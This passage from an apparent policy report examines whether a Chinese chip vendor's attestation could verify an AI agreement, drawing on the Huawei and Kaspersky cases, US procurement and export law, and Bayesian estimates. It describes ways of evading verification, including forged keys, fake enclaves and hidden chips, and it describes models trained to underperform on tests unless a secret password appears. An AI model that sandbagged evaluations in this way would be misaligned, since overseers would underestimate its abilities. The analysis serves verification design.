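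Memory handling was another weakness. The code was written in C, which has functions that copy data without checking whether it fits in the space available, and an attacker can use the overflow to take control. Huawei's own rules required programmers to use safer functions. On one circuit board that handled outside traffic, about 11% of the direct calls to the main family of copying functions still used unsafe ones. In places, programmers had redefined the name of a safe function so that it called the unsafe one, which would have misled a reviewer searching the code for unsafe calls. The HCSEC Oversight Board thought that some developers "may be actively working to hide bad coding practice".

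In 2019 HCSEC found critical flaws in Huawei's broadband equipment, and phone companies had to take what the board called extraordinary action. Huawei fixed the flaws, but the fix added a command that could switch off other layers of protection.

GCHQ did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused any of these defects. Huawei quoted that judgement in its *Media Statement Regarding the 2019 HCSEC Oversight Board Report* (2019) and said its products were more stable and reliable than the industry average. It also accepted the criticism and promised to spend $2 billion over five years to improve its software. GCHQ was unconvinced because it had seen no detailed plan.

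The judgement about interference is more reassuring about motive than about risk. If a product already has hundreds of accidental flaws, a state can exploit it without planting a backdoor, as long as it learns about one flaw before the inspectors do. If the state did plant a backdoor, it could make it look like another careless mistake. Bad code therefore makes it hard to tell honest vendors from dishonest ones. A verifier should treat clean, simple firmware as a security requirement for an attestation chip and reject firmware that its inspectors can't follow.

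### Why Britain removed Huawei from 5G

In January 2020 the British government decided that Huawei could stay in the country's networks under restrictions, one of which was that HCSEC continue its work. It reversed this decision on 14 July, requiring phone companies to stop buying Huawei's 5G equipment at the end of the year and remove what they had by 2027.

The immediate cause was a May 2020 US rule that cut Huawei off from chips made with American technology. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021), GCHQ was concerned that the rule would leave it and HCSEC unable to provide enough assurance for some products. The US government had also been pressing Britain to exclude Huawei, so the technical reason was probably not the only one.

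HCSEC began examining products with replacement components at the end of 2019. It expected to need much more hardware analysis to reach the same level of confidence, which would have limited how many products it could cover. Its inspectors had finally begun to match source code to binaries when the underlying circuits started to change. An AI verifier faces the same difficulty with Huawei's Ascend chips, as the company replaces Taiwanese dies with Chinese ones.

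The inspections of Huawei's code in Britain continued, but the oversight board's reports have not been made public since 2021. Total Telecom's *Concerns raised over government transparency relating to Huawei* could not establish whether the board was still writing them. City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years* repeats a claim in the Telegraph that Nadine Dorries, then the culture secretary, had decided not to publish. Other countries might want to see the evidence for accusing or clearing a party to an AI agreement, so the parties should agree in advance what their inspectors may publish.

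### Kaspersky's Global Transparency Initiative

Kaspersky launched its Global Transparency Initiative in October 2017, shortly after the US government ordered federal agencies to remove the company's software. It opened its first Transparency Center in Zurich the following year and later added others in Europe, Asia, Latin America, the Middle East and Africa.

Government officials and business customers can visit Kaspersky's centres by appointment. Depending on the type of visit, they can hear about the company's practices, read source code, or look at updates and malware-detection rules. They can also have the source code compiled and compare the result with the product on sale, a comparison that HCSEC struggled for years to make. However, visitors have only days to do this and can see the code only on Kaspersky's premises, while HCSEC's staff returned to the same products year after year.

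Kaspersky also moved much of its data processing to Switzerland. Its software sends information about suspicious files back to the company, and customers worried that the Russian state could read it. By the time the US Commerce Department made its decision, threat data from North American users went to Swiss servers.

### The 2024 prohibition

The Justice Department asked Commerce to investigate Kaspersky in August 2021. Nearly three years later, Commerce banned the company from selling antivirus and other cybersecurity software in the United States or to US persons. International Trade Insights (2024) notes that this was the first such action under a 2019 executive order on technology from foreign adversaries. New sales had to stop on 20 July 2024 and updates on 29 September.

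The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Final Determination* (2024) gives three grounds for banning Kaspersky's software in the United States. First, Kaspersky is subject to Russian law. Its founder and majority owner lives in Russia, much of its development takes place there, and the company did not dispute that it must comply with requests from the FSB, Russia's security service. Second, the software can collect sensitive data, because antivirus programs run in the core of the operating system and can read everything on the machine. Third, the same access would let someone install malware or withhold protective updates from a chosen customer.

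Kaspersky proposed several remedies, and Commerce rejected them all:

| Kaspersky's proposal or argument | Commerce's objection |
|---|---|
| Change the operations and staffing of the US business | Employees abroad, including in Russia, would still have technical access |
| Staff in Russia see only data that does not identify anyone | Managers can change that policy at will, and engineers could build in a way round it |
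| Safeguards stop malicious code from reaching users | Kaspersky could instead tell Russian hackers which machines have which weaknesses |
| Further technical and operational measures | They would not stop Kaspersky from withholding updates or misusing its access |

Even a perfect code review would not resolve several of these objections. Reviewers cannot tell from source code whether a company will withhold an update or pass on what it has learned about a customer's computer. Moving servers to Switzerland changes where the data is stored, but someone in Moscow with the right password can still access it.

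Commerce also found that none of the measures was "completely effective", a standard that few security measures of any kind would meet. Its published reasons concern what Kaspersky could do and cite no case in which it had done so. Commerce put its detailed answers to the company's arguments in a confidential appendix, so outsiders can't judge how carefully it considered those arguments.

Kaspersky replied publicly that Commerce had acted on the geopolitical climate and theoretical concerns instead of evaluating its products thoroughly. It said it had offered to let a trusted third party verify the products by checking both the data leaving customers' machines and the updates arriving on them. That would have dealt with more of Commerce's objections than the Transparency Centers did, although even a reviewer with the power to block updates could not have stopped Kaspersky from withholding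 them.

Kaspersky began closing its US business in July 2024. The US order does not apply to its centres in other countries, and the company has kept the initiative going there. The centres can still be useful to customers whose governments worry less about Russia than the US does, but they did not change the US government's decision.

### What carries over to chips

Updates should be easier to control for a chip than for antivirus software. Malware changes constantly, so a customer who delays Kaspersky's updates for a long review loses protection. Attestation firmware changes much less often. An agreement could freeze it at a version that both sides had inspected, and the verifier could reject reports from any other version until its experts had approved that version. Urgent security fixes would need a faster procedure.

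The verifier would still have to know which version of the code was running. The British phone companies owned their equipment and wanted HCSEC to find flaws, so the inspectors could ask them what was installed. A Chinese prover that was cheating would want to keep flaws hidden, so the verifier couldn't trust its answer and would again have to rely on the chip's own measurement.

Keys are a harder problem, because inspectors cannot tell from source code whether the vendor kept copies of them or what it has signed with them. Inspectors could watch a signing ceremony and confirm that the vendor certified the right chips that day, but they would not see a second ceremony held elsewhere with a copy of the key.

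Moving the root key to Switzerland would help only if nobody in China kept a copy or could order a signature remotely. The Commerce Department's objection to Kaspersky's staffing plan applies here too. It would be better to extend the idea of countersigning Hygon's chip keys, so that every new firmware version and every chip's certificate also needed the verifier's signature. The vendor could then no longer approve either alone, though it might still hold copies of keys.

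Chips are also harder to check than software because a verifier can't simply compare two files. HCSEC could compile Huawei's source code in Banbury, but a verifier cannot turn a chip's design files into silicon in its own laboratory. Even if it paid a factory to make the same design, it would still have to compare two chips with billions of transistors each. Laboratories can examine the circuits directly, but this is slow and often destroys the chip. Finding one chip clean also doesn't prove that the next one is, whereas identical copies of a binary need to be checked only once.

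### What the inspections achieved

HCSEC still gave Britain knowledge that a certificate could not have provided. In 2018 alone, its inspectors reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to phone companies. The HCSEC Oversight Board said it could give even limited assurance only because Britain understood the defects in Huawei's equipment fairly well, largely thanks to HCSEC. In 2019, GCHQ used that knowledge to tell Huawei how to fix particular products.

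Huawei also fixed security problems under pressure. One long dispute concerned another company's old operating system, which offered little protection once an attacker had broken into any part of it. By the end of 2019, Huawei and the phone companies had updated or replaced 17% of the affected circuit boards. In 2020 they dealt with another 35%, and 23% went out of support, leaving a quarter still to be fixed.

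Other governments also learned from HCSEC's work. *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019), a briefing by the law firm Skadden, described the 2019 report as the most detailed public expression of concern about Huawei's security by any national government up to then. Much of the earlier debate had relied on suspicion, but HCSEC supplied facts that Huawei accepted.

The board argued that finding so many problems showed that the system was working. That is fair for ordinary flaws, but it is weak evidence that inspection would catch deliberate backdoors, since nobody knows whether there were any to find. Inspection probably deters backdoors somewhat, because a vendor that hides one in code under permanent review risks exposure. The deterrent is weaker where the inspectors can't look, such as in the circuits or at the factory where the chip receives its key.

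An inspection centre for attestation firmware could inspect code more thoroughly than HCSEC did, because it would have far less to read. HCSEC's 39 people had to cover whole phone networks, while a similar team could spend years on the firmware of one chip. That would be much more scrutiny than the single week of attack testing behind the European certificate for Huawei's boot code.

HCSEC's history also suggests that the inspectors should insist on having the complete source code and build tools from the first day, and should check that nothing is missing by building the firmware themselves. They should also insist on choosing what to examine. In 2020 a contractual matter limited GCHQ's freedom to do that, and the HCSEC Oversight Board objected strongly. The inspectors would also need legal permission to do their work. When the United States put Huawei's British company on the Entity List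 in 2019, the listing also covered HCSEC, which had trouble obtaining the tools and equipment it used to inspect Huawei. In November 2020 Huawei and GCHQ moved the centre into a separate company that was not on the list.

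## US procurement bans and trade restrictions

The Entity List hampered HCSEC even though it was not aimed at British inspectors. A US verifier working with Chinese chips would face many more such rules, because Congress has spent years trying to keep Chinese hardware out of government systems. Procurement laws limit what agencies and their contractors may buy or use, and export rules limit what Americans may send to Chinese companies. Whether a US agency could lawfully rely on a Chinese root of trust therefore depends on who owns the machine, where it is, and which factory made its chips.

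### Section 889 and Huawei

The best-known ban is section 889 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2019. Since August 2019, Part A of the section has barred federal agencies from buying telecommunications equipment made by the Chinese manufacturers Huawei or ZTE. The ban also covers any system that uses such equipment as "a substantial or essential component", according to *Section 889 Policies*, a US government page.

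Part B took effect a year later. It bars agencies from contracting with companies that themselves use the equipment, according to Inside Government Contracts' *Section 889 Prohibition on Use of Covered Telecommunications Equipment by Federal Contractors* (2020). The ban applies even if the use is unrelated to government work, and Crowell & Moring's *Industry & DoD Push for Delay in Implementing the Section 889(a)(1)(B) Prohibition* explains that a machine anywhere in the company counts. Contractors have to look for such equipment and declare every year whether they use any.

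The statute does not define "telecommunications equipment", so it is unclear whether an Ascend server qualifies. The server is mainly a computer, but it contains networking hardware, and few contractors would risk their government business by assuming it is not covered. The law exempts equipment that can neither route traffic nor access user data, but a server has access to the data it processes.

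Section 889 doesn't name Hygon. One clause, reproduced on the federal contracting website Wifcon, extends it to other companies that the Secretary of Defense reasonably believes to be connected to the Chinese government, but only to their telecommunications and video surveillance equipment. A Hygon server would more likely fall under section 889 for containing a Huawei network card than for its Hygon processor.

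Agency heads could waive section 889 only during the first two years after each part took effect. That power ended in 2021 for the part covering purchases and in 2022 for the part covering contractors' use. The Director of National Intelligence can still grant a waiver in the interests of national security.

### Section 5949 and the chip factories

Section 5949 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2023 covers chips from SMIC and the Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC in almost any electronic product. The government can add other companies it considers connected to the Chinese state, according to *FAR Council Proposes Rule to Ban Purchases of Certain Semiconductor Products*, a law-firm briefing.

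The ban starts on 23 December 2027. The FAR Council, which writes federal purchasing regulations, proposed detailed rules in February 2026 in *Federal Acquisition Regulation Prohibition on Certain Semiconductor Products and Services*, though the final version could differ. Under the proposal, the ban covers even the smallest purchases, and sellers must make a reasonable inquiry into where their chips come from and certify the result. Commercial products with no alternative source get an extra year.

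Agencies may keep equipment they acquired before the start date and continue buying spare parts for it. A laboratory that expects to study Chinese servers therefore has good reason to buy them before the end of 2027.

An agency head can waive the ban for up to two years at a time if no compliant product is available at an acceptable price and the waiver is unlikely to harm critical national security interests. The Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence can each grant a waiver to any agency if critical national security interests require it. The FAR Council describes waivers as "a bridge to near-term compliance", so they would suit a trial better than a verification system meant to last for decades.

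### Extra rules for the Pentagon

Later defence acts added restrictions that apply mainly to the Pentagon:

| Provision | What it restricts | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Section 805, fiscal year 2024 | Contracts with companies on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, and with companies they control | Direct contracts since 30 June 2026; indirect purchases from 30 June 2027 |
| Section 850, fiscal year 2026 | Computers and printers made by companies on several US lists | At least 10% of purchases from other makers in fiscal year 2026, rising to 100% by fiscal year 2029 |
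| Section 1532, fiscal year 2026 | Chinese AI systems, including DeepSeek's, used by the Pentagon or its contractors | In the act signed in December 2025 |

The table's account of section 805 comes from Geopolitechs' *Beijing's Calibrated Response to the 1260H Designations*, and its account of section 850 comes from Baker McKenzie's *US President Signs Defense Policy Bill Significantly Expanding Authorities over Sanctions*. WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) covers section 1532.

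The list of Chinese military companies includes Huawei (Interos, *Section 1260H List Grows to 188 Companies*) and Sugon (Federal Register, *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies*, 2026). If Hygon is not listed itself, the Pentagon would have to decide whether Sugon's large stake in it amounts to control.

Section 850 applies to Chinese companies on the Entity List, including Hygon. But its coverage depends on who manufactured the computer, and Hygon mostly sells processors to other companies that build the servers. A server from Sugon would be covered, while a server that an unlisted company built with a Hygon processor might not be.

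Section 1532 could affect the safety tests, because a Pentagon team that ran a Chinese model would be using a Chinese AI system. The Secretary of Defense can grant case-by-case waivers for purposes including scientific research. For a section 805 waiver, Federal News Network's *DoD issues guidance as ban on Chinese companies takes effect* (2026) reports that contractors must give a "compelling justification" and a plan for phasing the products out. Such a plan makes little sense for a machine that the verifier needs because it is Chinese. It would be simpler to give the work to the Department of Energy, whose laboratories already have experience with nuclear verification.

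The defence act for fiscal year 2027 could change these rules again. The House passed its version in July 2026, which would ban the Pentagon from buying certain Chinese silicon-carbide chips, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026). These chips mostly handle electrical power, so the ban would not affect the root of trust. In mid-October, Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (2026) still compared the House text with a Senate committee's version.

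### The Commerce Department's powers

A 2019 executive order lets the Commerce Department block the import, purchase or use of information technology linked to a foreign adversary, or allow a transaction on conditions. Commerce later used the order against Kaspersky and, in January 2025, to restrict Chinese technology in internet-connected cars. The order does not ban all Chinese servers, but Commerce could act against Hygon's at any time, and its decision would bind private laboratories as well as government contractors. An agreement that relied on such servers would need a written commitment from Commerce not to restrict them.

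The US Commerce Department added Huawei to its Entity List in May 2019 and Hygon a month later. Americans may generally buy from listed companies, but sending them almost anything of US origin requires a licence. This includes unpublished technical information, so a US laboratory that found a flaw in a Hygon chip might need a licence to describe it to Hygon. The department's stated policy is to refuse licences for Hygon by default. Footnotes to the two companies' entries extend the licence requirement to many foreign-made goods that depend on US software or equipment.

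These footnotes form part of the argument in BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025), from Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security. The guidance warns companies everywhere that using a Huawei Ascend 910B, 910C or 910D may break US law. The argument runs as follows:

1. Chinese companies probably designed these chips with US software, or had them made with equipment based on US technology.
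2. Sending the design to the factory and the finished chips back to the designer therefore probably required US licences.
3. Unless someone can show that BIS granted those licences, BIS presumes a violation.
4. General Prohibition 10 forbids anyone who knows of a violation to buy, store, use or service the goods involved.

Penalties can include prison. The three chips are only examples, and the presumption covers any chip from a Chinese-headquartered company that exceeds the performance limits in an export category called 3A090. One of those limits multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation, and catches any AI chip that scores 4,800 or more. Huawei announced about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second for the Ascend 950, which gives

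1,000 × 8 = 8,000.

An ordinary Hygon server processor falls far below the limit, although Hygon's accelerators may not. In an exception that matters to verifiers, BIS will not take action against someone who obtains a chip solely for technical analysis "to determine the technical capabilities of an individual IC" (integrated circuit).

### A US agency buys a Hygon server

In December 2026 the Department of Energy could probably buy a Hygon server without a waiver, as long as it contained no Huawei telecommunications equipment. The department's security officials would still have to approve the server before anyone connected it to a network. The Pentagon would have more trouble, because section 805 bars it from contracting with Sugon, an obvious seller.

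From 23 December 2027, section 5949 would apply to both departments. The agency could not tell from public records whether SMIC makes Hygon's chips. Even if SMIC doesn't, the server might contain CXMT memory or a YMTC storage drive. The agency could replace those parts with Korean ones, but it would need a waiver to use a SMIC-made processor. The Secretary of Energy could grant one after consulting the Director of National Intelligence or the Secretary of Defense.

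If the server broke, returning it to Hygon for repair would require a US export licence, because Hygon is on the Entity List.

### A US contractor tests one in its laboratory

A contractor could probably also run the Hygon server today. The Ascend guidance doesn't cover its processor, and Part B of section 889 concerns Huawei and the other companies covered by that law. National Law Review's *Decoupling Chinese Chips* notes that, until the February proposal, it was unclear whether section 5949 would reach contractors' own use as Part B does. The certification in the proposal covers products that a company supplies to the government, which suggests that a contractor could keep such a machine on its own test bench. The ban would apply if the contractor later delivered that machine to an agency.

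Testing an Ascend server would be much riskier. BIS's exception covers studying an individual chip, but a verifier would want to attack a complete server, probably with eight accelerators, while it ran real models for months. That may still count as technical analysis, but BIS has not said so, and the contractor should get written permission first. The contractor would also have to consider whether the server was telecommunications equipment under Part B. If it was, the company could lose all its federal contracts over one test bench unless the Director of National Intelligence granted a waiver.

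A company with no federal contracts could avoid the problem with Part B but would still need to satisfy BIS. It couldn't use a federal grant to buy Huawei equipment, because section 889 also restricts grant money.

### US inspectors read a report from a chip in China

For a US agency, relying on a report signed under Hygon's or Huawei's root key is legally much simpler than buying the chip that signed it, because no procurement law restricts which evidence an agency may believe. If the chip stays in a Chinese data centre, the agency neither buys nor owns it, and inspectors can check its signature on an American laptop with software they wrote themselves.

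Section 889 covers services as well as equipment, so a US agency that paid a Chinese operator to run tests on Huawei machines might be buying a banned service. To avoid this, the agreement should require the prover to provide the tests at its own expense.

The harder question under the Ascend guidance is whether an inspection counts as "use", which General Prohibition 10 covers. Checking a saved signature is hard to describe as using the chip, but an inspector who sends encrypted test questions to an Ascend NPU and has it run a model on them is arguably using it. The guidance does not discuss inspections, and BIS could settle the matter by authorising them in writing.

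The inspectors' test software would also count as an export. US agencies may generally send equipment abroad for their own official use, but giving software to Huawei or Hygon, which are on the Entity List, would normally require a licence. Giving it to an unlisted operator would be easier.

### Engineers from both states design a device together

Joint design would face the most obstacles, because under US export rules even explaining unpublished technology to a Chinese engineer in person counts as an export. If the engineer works for Huawei or Hygon, Entity List restrictions also apply. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule* explains that US citizens also may not support the development or production of advanced AI chips in China that depend on US technology. A small chip that only signs measurements would be too slow to count as an advanced AI chip. However, the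 rules also limit the help Americans can give to factories that make advanced chips, so producing the small chip at such a factory could still be a problem.

If the two governments set up a new company for the project, it could still face Entity List restrictions. Under a BIS (2025) rule, any company at least 50% owned by listed companies faces the same restrictions as its owners. BIS suspended the rule as part of a trade truce and later extended the suspension to 10 January 2027 (BIS, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2026). A company set up in December 2026 with Huawei as majority owner could become restricted a few weeks later.

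American investment in such a company might also fall under the outbound investment limits that the latest defence act expanded. The Treasury has until about March 2027 to write the new rules. A project that the governments funded directly, without issuing shares, would probably avoid them.

The engineers could avoid much of the licensing by publishing the design, because export rules mostly exempt published technology. BIS also lets Americans share some technology, including certain cryptography, with listed companies for work on public standards. A common report format for Chinese and American chips might qualify, but unpublished circuits probably would not. The project would need BIS licences to share those circuits, and BIS would have to set aside its presumption of refusal to grant them.

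If SMIC made the finished device, section 5949 would bar US agencies from buying it after 2027, even though American engineers had helped design it. Making it in a third country would avoid that particular ban.

### China's restrictions on American chips

China also has restrictions. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, an AI chip that NVIDIA had designed to comply with US export limits. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for exported chips to report their location. It published no technical evidence, and NVIDIA denied that its chips had backdoors or a remote off switch.

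The proposals it cited were real, however, so Chinese officials had some reason to worry about later chips even if the H20 had no backdoor. A chip that can prove its location to the US government would be useful for verifying an agreement, but its owner might fear that it could also send other information.

China then moved from asking questions to limiting purchases. In September 2025 the regulator reportedly told large technology companies to stop buying another NVIDIA chip, the RTX Pro 6000D. Press reports in November described guidance that new state-funded data centres should use only Chinese AI chips and that projects less than 30% complete should remove foreign ones. Government offices had already received guidance favouring approved processors over those of Intel and AMD.

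In June 2026 China's Ministry of Finance barred government bodies from buying products made by 46 US companies. Geopolitechs describes the ban as China's first use of such a measure against American companies, and interprets it mainly as a signal that China could respond in kind to the Pentagon's list. Most of the 46 are defence companies that already sold little to the Chinese government. The ban also exempts US-invested businesses established in China.

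China has suspended some of its measures. In April 2025 it put 11 US entities on its "unreliable entity list", which bans them from trading with China or making new investments there. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026) reports that in November 2026 China extended its suspension of measures under the list by two months. The extended suspension ends at about the same time as the US suspension of its affiliates rule.

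A US negotiator therefore couldn't solve the problem of Chinese keys by proposing NVIDIA's keys instead. A state-funded Chinese data centre might not be allowed to install NVIDIA's chips, and if it installed them, its operators would worry about their model weights.

### What a treaty or statute would have to change

The US administration could authorise a small pilot without new legislation. BIS can issue licences and amend its guidance, and Commerce can promise not to block particular machines. The Director of National Intelligence can waive both section 889 and section 5949. But a permanent system built on waivers would be fragile, because some would need renewal every two years and a new administration could let them lapse. China would have little reason to open its data centres in return for access that one American official could end.

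An ordinary executive agreement cannot override these statutes. A treaty with the consent of two-thirds of the Senate can override earlier laws, but only if courts can apply it without further legislation. The United States usually passes an implementing statute for arms-control inspections, as it did in 1998 for the Chemical Weapons Convention. Such a statute would need to:

- define verification equipment narrowly and exempt it from sections 889 and 5949 and from the Pentagon's purchasing rules
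- protect contractors that test such equipment from losing other government work
- allow US engineers to discuss designs and flaws with Huawei and Hygon for verification purposes
- require agencies to keep the equipment off their other networks.

The last condition would address much of the concern behind the bans, since a Chinese server in an isolated laboratory would have no access to government data. The exemption could be modeled on the special provisions that export law already contains for equipment used by international nuclear and chemical-weapons inspectors.

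Congress could still ban verification equipment by accident, because it passes a defence act every year and a later statute normally prevails over an earlier one that conflicts with it. The implementing statute could direct courts to read later procurement bans as exempting verification equipment unless Congress expressly included it. That would not bind a future Congress, but it would make an accidental ban less likely.

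China would have to make matching changes. State-funded data centres would need permission to install any American or jointly designed equipment that the agreement required. For joint testing, China would also have to relax its two-day rule for reporting flaws. Otherwise, a participating Chinese company might have to report a flaw before the two sides had agreed on how to handle it.

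## What an attestation from the inspected state's own vendor can verify

US law lets an agency read a report signed under Hygon's or Huawei's root key, but the agency still has to decide how much of it to believe. That depends on who might be cheating:

- Only the operator cheats. A company hides a training run in its data centre, with no help from the chip vendor or the government.
- The operator and the vendor collude. The vendor signs false certificates or hands over keys, and both companies keep this from the government.
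- The state directs both companies and can order others to support the deception.

A cheating vendor's signature proves very little, whether or not the state is behind the cheating. State involvement matters because it could also make the other evidence a verifier might check unreliable. Two companies would struggle to falsify a factory's production records, a utility's meter readings and another vendor's reports, but a government might manage it.

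Huawei is an awkward case because it makes Ascend chips and also runs AI services on its own servers, so the vendor and the operator are sometimes the same company.

### How researchers treat an untrusted vendor

Most work on attestation does not consider that the vendor might lie. *TrustMee* (2026), a system for checking reports from different kinds of hardware, assumes that the certificates behind hardware roots of trust are secure. China's TCM standard and the GuardAIn design also rely on the manufacturer. Chinese authors seem to have published little on whether a foreign government could trust signatures that depend on the manufacturer.

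Researchers who study AI agreements are more suspicious. Baker and colleagues list untrusted supply chains among the severe problems of on-chip verification, along with chipmakers' mixed security records and the commercial pressure to put speed first. They think on-chip methods would give the clearest view of what AI chips compute, but they doubt that the security features of current and next-generation chips are robust enough. A verifier that distrusts the designer also loses some shortcuts, such as reading a chip's built-in performance counters, and has to measure the chip's activity from outside instead.

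Harack, Trager and colleagues reach a similar view in *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report. They doubt that a state could check an advanced chip after someone else has made it, because no known method can image tens of billions of transistors without destroying the chip.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, assume that a state might spend billions of dollars to evade verification, and they consider existing chips probably insecure against such a state. Better chips would take at least two more years, and each side would still need to trust that the other had not planted a backdoor in them. The 2026 *Summary* from their employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), warns that current chip security isn't designed to stop a well-resourced attacker from extracting a private key. Scher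 and Thiergart remain hopeful about verification overall, because they think physical access can often make up for a lack of trust in the technology.

### Six tasks and three kinds of cheating

The literature gives a verifier roughly six tasks. The table shows what a valid Chinese-signed report would establish for each.

| Task | Only the operator cheats | Operator and vendor collude | The state directs both |
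|---|---|---|---|
| Count declared chips | Each listed key belongs to a genuine chip | Nothing, though sales records may contradict the list | Nothing, and the state can alter the sales records |
| Locate them | Each chip is within a certain distance of a trusted server | Some machine with the key is within that distance | The same, and the state can place copies of the key at many sites |
| Show which firmware runs | The chip started with the approved firmware | The companies reported the approved hash | The state had the approved hash reported |
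| Certify a training run or its size | What the chips logged, if the logs are complete | The companies' account of the run | The state's account of the run |
| Test a model confidentially | The agreed test ran on the model with the reported hash, and the questions stayed secret | Nothing about the result, and the questions may have leaked | The same |
| Show that nothing undeclared runs | At best, that declared chips did no unlogged work | Nothing | Nothing |

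The entries for an operator acting alone are a best case, because they assume the operator can't break into its own chips. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's confidential-computing and root-of-trust technologies. Chinese chips have had less outside testing, so nobody can produce a comparable count for them.

### Counting and locating chips

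Suppose a company declares 10,000 accelerators at one site, then secretly moves 1,000 of them elsewhere. Harack and colleagues describe "liveness pings", in which each chip must answer a cryptographic challenge every few seconds. If the company can't extract the keys, the missing chips have to stay switched on and connected to keep answering. But if the vendor has kept copies of the keys, one ordinary server can answer for all 1,000, since one challenge per chip every five seconds requires only 200 signatures a second.

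Timing the answers can show roughly where they come from. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the US think tank IAPS, describes measuring how long a chip takes to reply to trusted servers in known places. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond and the signal has to go there and back, so a reply that arrives four milliseconds after the request must have come from within 600 kilometres of the server. An operator can make a chip seem further away by delaying its reply, but can't make it seem closer.

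However, this method locates the key, which may not be in the chip. Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracts the key can fake the chip's location, and a vendor with a copy wouldn't need to extract it. The result is also coarse, because moving a chip to a building 100 metres away changes the delay by less than a millionth of a second. IAPS proposes the method for exported chips, whose keys generally come from American vendors. For an Ascend chip in China, the same measurement would depend on Huawei's key.

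### Firmware and training runs

Knowing which firmware started matters mainly because of what that firmware can enforce. Baker and colleagues propose firmware and other system software that would make AI chips issue workload certificates, signed records of the code and data that produced a model. An operator might try to withhold an incriminating certificate, so each chip would keep a count in protected storage. If the count is 412 and the operator hands over 411 certificates, the verifier knows that one is missing.

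Using software to determine what the chips were really computing would be difficult even with an honest vendor, because an operator could disguise the weights of a forbidden model as harmless-looking output. Baker and colleagues list this as an unsolved research problem. A dishonest vendor could make the disguise unnecessary by supplying firmware that skips some certificates while reporting the approved hash.

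To judge the size of a training run, a verifier would also want to know how many operations the chips performed. NVIDIA's H100 already counts them, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes such counters as weak against an adversary, because they were built for debugging and are accessible through firmware. Counters designed for verification would take 18 months to four years to develop, according to an estimate Ansari cites, and another four years to spread widely. Ansari finds more generally that the mechanisms treaties need most are the least mature.

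Without reliable counters, the verifier can multiply the number of chips by their speed and running time, then check whether the declared work accounts for the total. This check would also reveal missing certificates. But Baker and colleagues point out that an untrusted designer might publish false performance figures.

For example, 10,000 chips running for 90 days provide 900,000 chip-days. Suppose that the operator declares enough work to fill all of them at the published speed, but the chips can secretly run 25% faster. The declared work then takes only

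900,000 / 1.25 = 720,000 chip-days.

That leaves 180,000 chip-days, equivalent to 2,000 chips for the whole period. If the chips' real speed were 25% above what Huawei has announced for the Ascend 950, and they achieved 40% of that real speed in practice, they could perform about 8 × 10^24 hidden operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A laboratory could detect the extra speed by timing a chip it had bought, unless unlocking that speed required a secret command.

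### Confidential evaluations

According to Baker and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute ran a pilot of confidential model testing with Anthropic and OpenMined, which develops privacy software, using existing confidential-computing features from trusted vendors. The same approach could work on Chinese hardware if the vendor were honest and the chip reported a hash of the model's weights. Scher and Thiergart add that the tested weights must match those in training or public use.

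A colluding vendor could certify a fake TEE, read the questions and return a safer model's answers. The verifier would be unlikely to notice, because the answers would look like those of a real model.

An operator may also be able to cheat without the vendor's help. Harack and colleagues describe training code that makes a model perform poorly unless a question contains a secret password. The chip would correctly report that the agreed test had run on the agreed weights, but the verifier would still underestimate the model's abilities. Preventing this requires better tests or access to the training code.

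### Undeclared activity

Undeclared work could run on known chips or on hidden ones. Workload certificates cover only known chips, since a hidden chip sends the verifier nothing. The vendor could help by supplying a complete list of the chips it has certified, which the verifier could compare with the operators' declarations, but a dishonest vendor would leave the hidden chips off the list.

Baker and colleagues also discuss chips that block prohibited work, perhaps by requiring a regularly renewed licence. Such chips would be of little use in a secret data centre even if nobody found it, but the vendor could still make an unlocked batch for the state.

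*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that finding hidden chips is the first part of verification to become impractical as dangerous models need less computing power. It cites Epoch AI's estimate of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI had identified the data centres that house 15% of them, and attributed about 1.12 million chips to China without tracing them to a particular company. Satellites reliably find sites that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 NVIDIA H100s, but may miss smaller sites.

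Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic about tracking new chips, because a few companies, including TSMC and three foreign memory makers, dominate production. That argument is weaker for Huawei's newest chips, because more of their production records are in China.

Hidden chips limit the value of every other check. Baker and colleagues reason that a prover will break the rules wherever detection is least likely. Suppose a verifier had a 90% chance of catching violations on declared chips but only a 20% chance of finding a secret data centre. A state that wanted to cheat would build the secret data centre and face a 20% risk of being caught.

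### How much a pass should change the verifier's mind

Suppose that a verifier initially sees a 20% chance that a site is cheating. Honest sites pass attestation 99% of the time and occasionally fail because of technical faults. If the state backs the cheating, a cheating site might pass 95% of the time. After a pass, the chance that the site is cheating is

(0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.99) ≈ 19%.

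The verifier has learned almost nothing. If a cheating operator has no help and passes only 10% of the time, the chance falls much further:

(0.2 × 0.10) / (0.2 × 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.99) ≈ 2.5%.

These probabilities are invented, but they show that a pass is informative only if cheating sites are much less likely to pass than honest ones. Repeating the test doesn't solve the problem. Ten passes in a row would reduce suspicion of a state-backed site only to about 14%, even if each result were independent. In practice, a forged certificate that works once will usually work every time, so later passes would add very little.

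A failure would be more informative. State-backed cheats fail 5% of the time in this example and honest sites 1%, so a single failure raises the chance of cheating to

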